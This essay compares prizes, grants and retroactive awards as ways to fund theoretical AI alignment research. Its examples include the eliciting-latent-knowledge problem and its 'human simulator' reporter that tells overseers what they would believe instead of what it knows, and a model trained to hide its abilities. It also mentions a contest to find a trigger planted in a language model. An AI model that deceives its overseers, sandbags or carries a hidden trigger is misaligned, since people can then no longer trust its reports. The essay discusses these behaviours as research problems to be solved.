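# Prizes and grants as ways to pay for theoretical AI alignment research

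## What a theoretical alignment result is, and the ways to pay for one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Much of this research consists of experiments on existing models. A smaller part, alignment theory, produces definitions, theorems, algorithms and counterexamples that bear on how to train AI systems to behave as intended, including systems far more capable than today's. A funder can pay for this work up front based on a plan, pay on delivery of a solution, or promise to pay later for whatever turns out well. Economists have long compared such arrangements, usually for products like drugs, vaccines or machines, which the buyer can at least describe. A funder of alignment theory often can't describe the result it wants, and the benefit may come only when AI systems are much more capable than they are now.

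### One problem: eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on neural networks, published the field's best-known example in December 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault with a diamond in it. The vault has a camera, and its many locks, traps and other devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would rate highly.

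Some action sequences lead to a video that looks fine even though the diamond is missing. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives lay readers the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The system could also find such a trick by itself, since a search for good videos doesn't distinguish a safe diamond from a picture of one. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this thin sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The knowledge is latent because it is inside the network, where nobody watching the video can see it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report honestly what it knows, even where humans cannot check.

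The natural approach is to add a second output to the network, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. One would train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any attentive person can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator instead predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and outputs that conclusion. On easy cases the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers.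 If the labelers make even one mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. With the photograph over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there.

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter, and the builder must show that the world is impossible or start again. Suppose the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool others who are watching, and label the results truthfully. A reporter that imitates the watchers now gets answers wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal watcher, one who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter passes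 training but fails when the AI finds a trick that relies on physics no human understands.

One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, even if that failure is unlikely. The standard is this strict for fear that methods that work on systems of human ability will fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find others. Christiano and colleagues concede that the problems they study may never arise. Researchers still work on ELK, though much of the recent work is experimental. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters and trains language models under supervision of varying quality, in the hope that they will then answer as if to an ideal evaluator. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to hide its ability on a code-vulnerability task, so that others can try to elicit it. The researchers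 released the weights, data and code, so another team can run them. Theorists have nothing comparable to release, and their results vary a great deal in how easily anyone can judge their quality.

### Kinds of result, from easy to hard to check

A proof of a stated conjecture comes closest to something a funder could order in advance. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states such a conjecture, inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Take a circuit that scrambles strings of 30 bits reversibly, so that no two inputs give the same output. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the scrambling were random, each of these would have about one chance in a thousand of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance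 of finding none would be roughly e^(−1024), or e^(−2^n) for strings of 3n bits and n zeros. A circuit with no such case therefore ought to have some special structure that explains why. The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every such circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The center cares because a trained neural network is also surprising, in that it makes far fewer errors than a random one, and the center would like to know that an explanation always exists.

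Because the computational no-coincidence conjecture is stated formally, outside researchers can work on it. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a class of random neural networks as a promising setting for it. But it is still hard to define what would count as solving the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center's first version was worthless because a program could satisfy it by running the circuit on a few random inputs and ignoring the explanation, and the center says it would revise the present version if someone found a similar shortcut. The center also thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A prize for a proof might therefore never be claimed, and it would not reward the outcome the center most wants, which is a checking program that very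 likely works.

Proofs also take effort to check. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two independent theorists, offered a bounty for a proof of one of their conjectures. After spending most of four months on it themselves, they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through it for about 20 hours before they found a fatal flaw, and needed several more days to be sure the flaw was real. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the step, and a new proof came a year later.

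A counterexample usually takes less work to check, since the reader has to follow only one case. In ELK the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows better. But the breaker supplies a description of a possible world, and people can disagree about whether that world is possible. Now and then a theorem rules out a whole family of methods at once. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the training feedback contains no errors. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It doesn't cover methods that look at the network's internals, which the Alignment Research Center suspected a solution would need in its 2022 call for proposals, *Prizes for ELK proposals*.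 It also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address the case that troubled Christiano and colleagues most, in which the predictor's concepts match none of ours.

That theorem relies on a definition of an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. Definitions are also results, but a proof cannot show that a definition is the right one. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's, and proves that, without further constraints, no more general conditions would guarantee this. A competent reader can verify the proof, but people will learn whether the concepts inside real AI systems meet the conditions only by trying to use them.

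A proposal, such as a new method of training the reporter, is hard to judge because it succeeds only if nobody can break it, and failing to find a counterexample this month is weak evidence that nobody will find one next month. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts the entries to its contest by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group of entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can pass that test by using the internal state to pick a random story that fits the video. An essay arguing that a line of research deserves attention is the hardest kind of result to check. The passages in which Christiano and colleagues defend work on the worst case are an example. Readers can judge the reasons, but only the later history of AI could confirm them.

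### Why such work goes short of money

Economists call a published theorem a public good: any number of people can use it without using it up, and its author can't exclude those who haven't paid. The inventor of a drug can patent it and charge for it, but nobody can patent a mathematical truth. An AI company that paid for a solution to ELK would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors and the public, so each company has reason to wait for someone else to pay. The problem is worse if Christiano and colleagues are right that the failures they worry about may be hard to study until the danger is very close. A good result can then go years before any test shows that it was good, leaving its author little to show an employer or a tenure committee in the meantime.

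### The instruments

A *grant* is money that a funder pays before the work is done, based on a proposal or a person's record. The researcher keeps it even if the work produces no result. A *salaried post* also pays ahead of results, but it pays for a person's time rather than a particular project, and the employer can redirect the work as it goes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short notice announcing the ELK report, was also a job advertisement.

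An *inducement prize* is money that a funder promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal, and pays only if somebody does. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. A solution could be an algorithm of the required speed or a proof, under some accepted assumption, that none exists. Nobody solved either question, and the center closed the offer with three awards of $500 for partial contributions, according to its *Matrix completion prize results*.

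A *research contest* has a deadline, and judges pay the best entries whether or not any of them solves the problem. The ELK competition of early 2022 was mostly a research contest, despite the word "prizes" in its name, because the Alignment Research Center chose the winners itself and paid for ideas that did not solve ELK. Competitions often mix the two forms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the center's 2026 competition, in which entrants write algorithms that estimate the average output of a random neural network within a fixed computing budget and are ranked by a numerical score. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the center also awards $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that, in its own opinion, most improves understanding. The center describes its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its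 agenda, so their record is weak evidence about what a prize could do for its main problems.

An *advance market commitment* is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if it meets a given specification. The familiar use is for vaccines. Like an inducement prize, it pays on delivery, but it pays by the unit, so the developer's income depends on making a product that people will use. A theorem has no units to sell, because one copy serves everybody, so a funder who wanted to use this instrument for alignment theory would first have to find something to count.

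Two other instruments reward past work. A *recognition prize*, such as the Fields Medal, is awarded for past work without a goal announced beforehand. A *retroactive award* is a payment that the funder decides on after the work is done, when its value is easier to see. The two overlap and differ mostly in purpose. A recognition prize honours a person, and the sum need not reflect the value of the work. A retroactive award pays for a particular piece of work roughly according to its value, and a funder who makes such awards regularly gives researchers a reason to start work in the hope of one. When the Alignment Research Center opened its ELK contest, it also paid between $1,000 and $5,000 for each of four proposals that people had already made.

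### What the choice depends on

The choice between a grant and a prize depends largely on who knows which researchers are able. A funder who can recognise able researchers can give them grants and let them work without interference. Sometimes only the researcher knows, as when a student with no publications happens to have learned the right technique in another field. An open prize lets that student compete, because the funder only has to judge the entry.

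An inducement prize needs a success criterion, which is a rule for deciding that someone has delivered the result, and experts who will spend the time to apply it. The criterion for the matrix questions fit in one sentence. The center wrote no such rule for a training method that must survive every counterexample anyone could devise, and relied on its own discretion. A grant-maker instead has to judge in advance whether the plan and the person look promising, while a funder who pays retroactively can wait to judge until there is more evidence.

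The ways of paying also differ in who bears the risk of failure and how long the researcher waits for money. If the work fails, a grant's funder loses the money, while a researcher competing for a prize loses months of unpaid work. Until a prize is awarded, the researcher has to live on savings or another job. A retroactive award involves the longest wait. For a method like those the ELK contest sought, it could last until AI systems can fool the people who check them.

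## The case for prizes: pay only for solutions

The main argument for prizes is that researchers often know their own chances better than a funder does. They know what they have tried, how much time they have and whether they have an idea worth pursuing. The funder can ask, but an applicant who needs the money will sound confident whether or not she is. Belleflamme (2014), in *To induce innovation, should we praise the prizes?*, quotes the economists Clancy and Moschini, who observe that research skills are unevenly spread and that outsiders typically can't see them. Once the funder has paid, it also has trouble telling bad luck from lack of effort, a problem economists call moral hazard.

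An inducement prize pays nothing for a failed attempt, so someone who privately thinks he has one chance in a hundred won't enter, while someone who thinks she has one in five may. Economists call this self-selection. People decide whether to enter based on what they know about their own abilities, so the funder doesn't have to find that out. The funder doesn't have to supervise anyone either, since, as Belleflamme notes, the innovator keeps the initiative and makes the decisions. If everyone fails, the funder keeps the money.

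The stock example is the prize that the British government offered in 1714 for a method of finding longitude at sea. According to *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?* (Davis and Davis, 2004), most of the interest was in methods that used the position of the stars. The top prize of £20,000 went to John Harrison, an amateur clockmaker, who insisted that an accurate enough clock would work, because a sailor can find longitude by comparing Greenwich time with local time. A grant committee of the day would probably have backed the astronomers. One famous winner is weak evidence for prizes in general, though, because prizes that nobody wins are less likely to become famous.

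### A hundred researchers and one problem

Suppose 100 researchers could work on a problem in alignment theory. Five of them each have a 20% chance of solving it, and the other 95 each have a 1% chance. An attempt costs $50,000, mostly in lost salary, and attempts succeed or fail independently. Each researcher knows her own chance, but the funder knows only that five of the 100 have the higher one.

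If the funder picks five people at random and gives each a $50,000 grant, it spends $250,000. More than three-quarters of the time, none of the five able people will be picked. The chance that somebody solves the problem is about 9%.

Suppose the funder instead offers a prize R of $500,000 for a solution, with the winner chosen at random if several people succeed. If there are n entrants, each with a chance p of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Each entrant is equally likely to win, so each one's expected winnings are R(1 − (1 − p)^n)/n. With five entrants at 20%, the chance of a solution is 67% and each entrant's expected winnings are about $67,000. That is more than the $50,000 an attempt costs, so all five try. A researcher with a 1% chance could expect at most $5,000, even if nobody else entered, and so stays out. The funder's expected payout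 is 67% of $500,000, or about $336,000. To reach the same 67% with grants by lot, it would have to make about 55 grants, at a cost of about $2.75 million.

The funder doesn't need to set the prize exactly right. Any prize above about $372,000 attracts all five able researchers, and the others would start to enter only at around $8 million. The range is this wide because the able researchers are twenty times as likely to succeed as the others.

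A prize that nobody wins costs the funder nothing. But because nobody enters at an expected loss, the average payout has to cover the expenses of everyone who tries, including those who fail. At $372,000, the lowest prize that attracts all five researchers, the expected payout is $250,000, which is what the five spend. At $500,000, the funder pays them $86,000 more than that on average. A funder who already knew who the five were could give each of them a grant and have the same 67% chance of a solution for $250,000. So the prize has an advantage in this example only because the funder doesn't know who is able, and defenders of grants reply that funders usually know more than that.

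### When a prize suits the problem

In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Oscar Delaney makes the case for prizes to people who now have money to give to AI safety. He calls grants "push" funding and prizes "pull" funding, and thinks pull funding makes sense when the funder knows the target but not how to reach it or who is best placed to try. If the winner were easy to predict, the funder might as well pay that person in advance. Solutions should also be easy to verify, to save time and avoid disputes, and he gives mathematical proofs as an example of work that is far easier to check than to produce. Finally, the funder should want publicity and be able to get it, because researchers will put more effort into winning a famous prize than the cash alone would justify. In the example above, if the honour of winning were worth another $100,000 to each researcher, a prize of about $272,000 would attract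 the same five people.

Delaney's historical example is the driverless-vehicle competitions run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which brought people of varied backgrounds into the field. A more recent example is a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Entrants had to identify a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in a language model whose weights anyone could download. Judging was easy because the organisers knew the answer.

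Delaney also argues that a funder whose investments are growing fast would rather pay later, and he thinks waiting could easily more than double what the money achieves. A reader of his post objects that this works only if the funder expects a better return than the researcher. If everybody's money doubles in a year, a researcher values £1 million today as much as £2 million next year, so the funder has to promise twice as much. The objection seems right, and a researcher without savings may prefer early money even more strongly, because she needs it to do the work. Two of Delaney's other points don't depend on rates of return. AI systems may later be able to do much of the judging, which would save scarce experts' time. Researchers who worry that taking money from employees of AI companies would hurt their reputation may also be more comfortable with a prize that independent judges award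 by published criteria.

Delaney acknowledges that people will exploit a badly worded rule, that a large prize can pull researchers away from more important work, and that the winner might have done the work anyway. He doubts that anyone can specify a solution to the alignment problem, or to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. He prefers prizes for devices that verify how people use computing hardware, because engineers can describe those devices precisely. Challenge Works runs prizes itself and has little reason to understate what they can do, but its *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) finds wide agreement in the research literature that prizes complement rather than replace other ways of supporting innovation.

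### Who knows what

Economists worked out much of this theory for inventions, where the main alternative to a prize is a patent. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal treatment of how unequal information should guide the choice. In his model, innovators know more than the government, and the best instrument depends on how much more. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, summarize him as finding that prizes are better than patents if the government's information is good enough.

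The holder of a patent charges a monopoly price, so some people who would benefit from the invention go without it, which economists call a deadweight loss. But the government doesn't have to judge what a patented invention is worth, because an inventor who expects few buyers won't invest, and one who guesses wrongly bears the loss. With a prize, everyone can use the invention for free, but somebody has to decide beforehand how much to pay for it. A sponsor who commissions research under a contract must also choose worthwhile projects, but can negotiate with several firms to find out which is the most efficient.

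Gallini and Scotchmer start from the case in which everyone knows the cost and value of every project. A public sponsor then does best to choose the projects with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery. Patents, unlike payment on delivery, are justified only if the sponsor lacks some of this information. But Gallini and Scotchmer add that simple prizes, patents and auctions all fail to pool what different people know. One firm may be able to do a project cheaply but think it worthless, while a rival has good reason to think it valuable but would find it expensive. The lower-cost firm would go ahead if the two shared what they knew, but otherwise perhaps neither would.

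Patents are not available for alignment theory, which leaves prizes, contracts and grants. A sponsor who offers a prize must know roughly what a result is worth. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) concludes that no single mechanism is best and that comparisons make sense only within a specific kind of creative work.

Even when the sponsor knows a result's value, an open prize doesn't always go to the best researcher. If there is room for only one firm, Gallini and Scotchmer see no reason to expect that the one that enters will have the lower cost. Suppose two researchers are both certain to solve a problem, one for $40,000 and the other for $60,000, and the prize is $70,000. If both try, each can expect $35,000 and loses money. If the more expensive one starts first, the cheaper one has reason to stay away. The hundred researchers in the earlier example avoided this only because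 the prize was large enough for all five able people. In theory, the sponsor can avoid it by offering a menu that combines fixed payments with prizes tailored to each firm, designed so that each firm's choice reveals how efficient it is. A simple prize is the best instrument when only one researcher is qualified, because a prize equal to the result's social value makes that researcher weigh costs and benefits exactly as society would.

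### Too many entrants, or too few

A fixed prize can also attract the wrong number of able people. Suppose instead that there are plenty of researchers with a 20% chance of success, and that a solution is worth $500,000, the same as the prize.

| Entrants | Chance of a solution | Expected winnings of each | Value added by the last entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 59% | $74,000 | $51,000 |
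| 5 | 67% | $67,000 | $41,000 |
| 8 | 83% | $52,000 | $21,000 |
| 9 | 87% | $48,000 | $17,000 |

Suppose a solution is worth $500,000, the funder offers a prize of that amount, and each entrant spends $50,000 for an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. Researchers keep entering as long as their expected winnings exceed $50,000, so eight enter. The eighth spends $50,000 but raises the chance of a solution by only about four percentage points, which is worth $21,000. Four entrants would be best for society. The other four enter because each counts her whole chance of winning as a gain, including the part she takes from her rivals. The funder can correct this by offering less than the solution is worth. A prize of $350,000 would attract exactly four entrants. If the solution were worth $5 million and the funder still offered $500,000, too few researchers would enter, since eight would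 compete when fourteen would be best.

The extra entrants in this example at least make independent attempts. More effort is wasted when they all pursue the same idea. If the five able researchers all relied on one approach with a 20% chance of working, the chance of a solution would be 20% however many of them tried. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare the efficient set of projects with the set that competing rivals choose, and remark that in basic research there is sometimes only one right approach, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this is approach A and a 20% chance that it is approach B, and that two researchers compete for a prize. If both take A, each has a 25% chance of winning. Switching to B would lower a researcher's chance to 20%, so both stay with A and the problem has a 50% chance of being solved.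 A funder who could assign one researcher to each approach would raise that to 70% for the same money.

Delaney points out that prizes also discourage people from sharing early results, useful tools and failed lines of research, so different teams repeat each other's intermediate steps. In a problem like ELK, where entrants propose methods and then find the counterexamples that defeat them, an entrant may repeat a failure that earlier entrants didn't publish. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share them.

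### How large the prize should be

Shavell and van Ypersele study a single researcher who knows how valuable her invention will be, and a government that knows only the probability of each possible value. The researcher spends k on research and succeeds with probability p(k), which rises with k at a decreasing rate. If the reward is r, she chooses k to maximize p(k)r − k. If the invention is worth s to society, the socially best k maximizes p(k)s − k. The two choices of k are the same when r equals s. A government that doesn't know s does best to set r at the expected value of s.

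With a fixed reward, the researcher does the same amount of work whatever the invention is worth. Suppose her chance of success is √k/5,000 if she spends k dollars, so she has to spend four times as much to double it, and the invention is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $9 million. The best fixed reward is $5 million, and she spends $250,000 in either case. The right amount would have been $10,000 for the less valuable invention and $810,000 for the more valuable one.

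In this model the funder doesn't need to know how hard the problem is, because the reward doesn't depend on p(k). This is an advantage for a funder who can't estimate anyone's chances, but it holds only when there is one researcher. When several compete, as in the table above, the funder has to know their chances and costs to decide how far below the full value to set the reward.

Shavell and van Ypersele recommend linking the reward for a product to the quantity sold, which reveals some of its value afterwards, but a theorem has no sales. However, the loss in their model arises because the researcher knows the value and a fixed reward gives her no reason to act on it. A theorist who thinks she can prove a conjecture about neural networks may know her own chances very well, but she probably has no better idea than the funder whether the proof will matter in ten years. If neither knows, a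 reward equal to the expected value leads to the best amount of work that anyone could choose in advance. The funder still has to estimate that expected value. Davis and Davis warn that a prize that is too small attracts too little effort, that one that is too large draws effort away from better uses, and that the true value may emerge only afterwards.

### What the result depends on

In the hundred-researcher example, the five able people must have the money to fund their own work and be willing to risk it. Each would spend $50,000 for about a 13% chance of winning, with an average gain of $17,000 after costs. Many sensible people would decline. If researchers would enter only when their expected winnings were twice their costs, the prize would have to rise to about $744,000 and the expected payout to $500,000. Researchers must also judge their own chances accurately, since the wrong people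 will enter if they overrate themselves.

The funder has to be able to recognise a solution. If a plausible but wrong proof could win, the 95 weak researchers would have a reason to enter too. Gallini and Scotchmer note that under a patent system people pay to establish an invention's merits only when a dispute goes to court, whereas a prize sponsor who wants to pay what each invention is worth has to examine every claim. Where no rule settles the matter, somebody has to use judgement. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill preferred patents to state rewards because a patent "leaves nothing to anyone's discretion". Hanson's *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (1993) favours prizes for basic research, but notes that an ordinary prize has to either name an accomplishment whose value people can foresee or give the judges latitude, which can hide bias.

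Finally, researchers have to believe that the funder will pay. The French prize for preserving food, which Wright also discusses, dates from 1795, but Nicolas Appert, the inventor of canning, did not receive it until 1810. In 15 years a private funder can run out of money or change its mind. Gallini and Scotchmer worry, in the case of vaccine prizes, that it is easy to invent reasons for withholding an award, and Delaney advises setting up a prize through a reputable body that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Doubt reduces entry quickly. If the five able researchers thought the funder had a 50% chance of not paying, they would treat the $500,000 as $250,000. One of them working alone would then just break even, and a second would have no reason to join.

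## The case for grants: pay researchers before the result exists

A researcher with a grant has the money before she starts, so she doesn't have to wonder whether the funder will pay. Theory needs little equipment, but a theorist still needs an income during the months or years before she has a result, and few people can support themselves for that long.

Whether an able researcher in the example of the hundred should stake $50,000 on a 13% chance of winning $500,000 depends on her wealth. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. On that assumption, a researcher with $100,000 in savings should stay out, and she would need about $600,000 to make competing against the other four worthwhile. Even with no rivals, and so a 20% chance, she would need about $190,000. She can't buy insurance against failure, because an insurer couldn't tell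 whether she had really tried. A funder with dozens of projects can bear the risk more easily, since each failure costs it only a small part of its budget. Hanson's *Patterns of Patronage* (1998) summarizes the standard theory, in which paying for effort is attractive when the funder can take more risk, has a better idea of whom to hire and can cheaply check that people are working.

### A panel that knows whom to fund

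In the example, the prize loses its advantage if a panel of experts has read everyone's earlier work and can identify the five able researchers. Five grants of $50,000 then give the same 67% chance of a solution as the prize. The grants cost $250,000, while the prize would cost an average of $336,000, or $500,000 if researchers would enter only when their expected winnings were twice their costs.

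Grants can still cost less than the prize if the panel makes some mistakes. The prize costs $500,000 per solution, since the funder pays only when somebody succeeds. Five grants cost $250,000 whether or not anyone succeeds, so they cost less per solution on average if the chance of success is above 50%. If four of the five grantees are able, the chance is 59%. If three are, it is almost exactly 50%, and the two methods cost about the same. If only one is, it is 23%, and the grants cost more than $1 million per solution.

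A panel that can't pick the five may still be able to draw up a shortlist that includes them. Funding six people costs $300,000, slightly less than the prize's average payout, and funding seven costs slightly more. If the researchers dislike risk as much as in the last example, even funding ten costs no more than the prize. In a small field, where experts have usually read one another's work, a panel could plausibly draw up a good shortlist of people who have published, but it will do worse with people who haven't.

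### Paying before anyone can name the result

An inducement prize also requires someone to think of a goal first. Maurer and Scotchmer think funders can compare ways of paying only within a particular creative setting, and they distinguish two. In one, everyone knows the need but nobody has the solution, as with longitude, so a sponsor can post a prize with a performance standard. In the other, nobody notices the need until one person has the idea, which they call a scarce idea. A sponsor can't write a performance standard for an idea it hasn't thought of, so it can set the reward only afterwards.

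Alignment theory includes both settings. Eliciting latent knowledge is now a stated need, but no outsider could have offered a prize for solving it before Christiano and colleagues described the vault, the predictor and the two kinds of reporter. The same is true of the computational no-coincidence conjecture, whose first version turned out to be worthless. Someone had to be free to write that version, notice the flaw and write a better one, and a prize would not have paid for any of these steps.

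With a grant, the applicant supplies the idea. The funder only has to find it promising, which is much easier than specifying it. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, argue that grants are likely to be more effective than patents, prizes or procurement contracts for supporting early-stage research. They also note that economists have studied grants less than prizes or patents, and Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, make the same point. The theory of prizes is therefore more developed, but that is not evidence about which works better.

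### Why a grantee does the work

A researcher paid in advance may take the money and do nothing, or "go to the beach", as Maurer and Scotchmer put it. The funder can't watch him and can't get its money back. Maurer and Scotchmer explain why grants work anyway with a model in which the funder's only threat is to refuse future grants to anyone who fails to deliver.

In the model, a researcher has on average λ ideas a year. Each idea costs c to carry out, and the funder pays a grant of ρ for it. If she pockets a grant, she saves c. But she loses all her future grants, each of which would have left her with ρ − c after costs. With a yearly discount rate of r, those lost gains are worth (λ/r)(ρ − c) today. She does the work if

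c ≤ (λ/r)(ρ − c).

Suppose an idea costs $50,000 to carry out, the discount rate is 10% and the grant is $60,000. A researcher who has one idea every two years would save $50,000 by taking the grant without doing the work, but would lose future gains worth $50,000, so she is on the borderline. Researchers who have ideas more often will do the work, while those who have them less often do better to take one grant and never be funded again. The threat of losing future grants therefore sorts researchers by how often they have ideas, which the funder can't observe directly.

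To keep researchers who have only one idea in five years, the funder would have to pay everybody $75,000 per grant, including people who were already willing to work for $60,000. If it knew how many ideas each person had, it could pay the most creative researchers less per idea, and they would still earn more per year because they would get more grants.

The threat of losing future grants is weaker when the programme may not last. If there is a further 20% chance each year that the funder will close it, a researcher discounts future grants at about 30%, and the borderline grant for one idea every two years rises from $60,000 to $80,000. If the funder makes only one round of grants, the threat disappears, except through the researcher's reputation with other funders.

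Maurer and Scotchmer assume that a researcher who does the work always delivers, and they say the argument must change if honest researchers can fail. In alignment theory, they usually do. The able researchers in the example fail four times out of five, so a funder who dropped people after one failure would lose most of its best grantees. The funder could wait for a longer record, since after five attempts 33% of the able researchers would have had no success, compared with 95% of the others, but five attempts may take many years. The funder would probably do better to examine what the failed attempt produced. Someone who has spent a year on a method for training honest reporters should be able to show the counterexamples that defeated it, and an expert can tell from these whether the researcher did the work.

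Maurer and Scotchmer also limit their argument to small, frequent advances. It doesn't carry over to work like nuclear fusion, where even the best project may fail and a researcher may have only one chance to deliver. There they suggest that a company share the expense with the government in return for the patent, because a company won't put money into an idea it thinks is worthless. A funder of alignment theory has no patent to offer. A full solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge looks more like fusion than like ordinary science, so a funder has to pay for smaller pieces, such as a counterexample or a proof of a special case, if the threat of losing future grants is to work.

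### Sharing what doesn't work

When a problem has several possible approaches, researchers learn which ones look promising as they work. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that a public funder can use this knowledge to move money between approaches, provided that researchers report what they find. Competitors for a patent have a motive to hide useful results and exaggerate their progress, because each wants the others to drop out. Their rivals know this and don't believe their claims. Competitors for a prize with a single winner have the same motives. Grantees lose much less by publishing a partial result, and a funder can make publication a condition of the next grant.

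Maurer and Scotchmer use fusion as their example. By the early 1950s, physicists understood nearly all of about twenty approaches. In the 1960s the Soviet design, the tokamak, pulled ahead in trials, and by 1972 researchers outside the Soviet Union had completed or begun at least seventeen tokamaks of their own. Maurer and Scotchmer think that private competitors might have suppressed the evidence. However, when they wrote in 2003, none of the approaches had met its goals and no experiment had definitely ruled any of them out. Sharing results lets everyone move to the most promising approach, but they may do so too early. A funder can keep a few people working on the unfashionable approaches, if it is willing to take the risk.

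In their model, sharing also lets the same budget support more progress, because researchers who can read everyone else's results have more ideas and therefore more to lose by cheating. This effect could be large in theoretical work, where another person's failed proof may be the main thing a newcomer needs to read.

### Tolerating early failure

Keeping a grantee at work doesn't necessarily get her to try something new. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies a person who can idle, use a familiar method or try an untested one. The untested method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success shows that it is better than the familiar one.

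A researcher with a two-year grant might have to choose between a familiar method and a new one. The familiar method gives a publishable result in half of all years. The new one gives a result either every year or never, and she puts the chance that it works at 35%. If she tries the new method in the first year and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, she can expect 1.025 results over the two years, compared with exactly one if she uses the familiar method throughout. But if the funder ends the grant of anyone without a result in the first year, she can expect 0.7 results if she starts with the new method and 0.75 if she uses the familiar one. If she wants as many results as possible, a rule meant to weed out poor researchers therefore discourages her from trying the new method.

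In Manso's model, the funder can't see which method a person uses and can influence that choice only through how it pays. To encourage the new method, it should pay nothing for an early success, which is more common with the familiar method. It should pay for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. If the new method is risky enough, the funder should even pay for an early failure, because failure is then better evidence than two successes that someone tried the new method. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder has to commit to these payments in advance. A series of short contracts can't reproduce the best long one, and in some cases can't get anyone to try the new method, because rewarding success in a single year attracts people who play safe and rewarding failure attracts people who idle.

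In the model, the threat of ending the contract discourages both idling and exploring, so it can help or hurt depending on which the funder has more reason to worry about. Maurer and Scotchmer's researchers can only work or idle, so their analysis captures only the useful effect.

Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. Those whose pay ignored early results and rewarded later ones explored more, and were more likely to discover a better business strategy, than those who earned a fixed wage or a share of all their profits. This weakens the simplest case for grants, because a grant that pays the same whatever happens is rather like a fixed wage. The experiment supports forgiving early failures while also rewarding people who do well in the end, perhaps with a renewal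 or a job.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the effect in the careers of real scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biology, chooses people rather than projects. It supports them for years, treats the first review leniently and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health, a government agency, pays for specific projects, reviews them more often and is less forgiving of failure. Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s. Because the institute picks scientists who are already successful, the researchers chose a comparison group of several hundred government-funded biologists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to the biologists whose records were most like the appointees', then compared how each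 group's output changed over time.

Azoulay and his coauthors estimate that appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. Appointees also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper. An increase in both very highly cited and little-cited papers is what one would expect if the scientists were taking larger risks. Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

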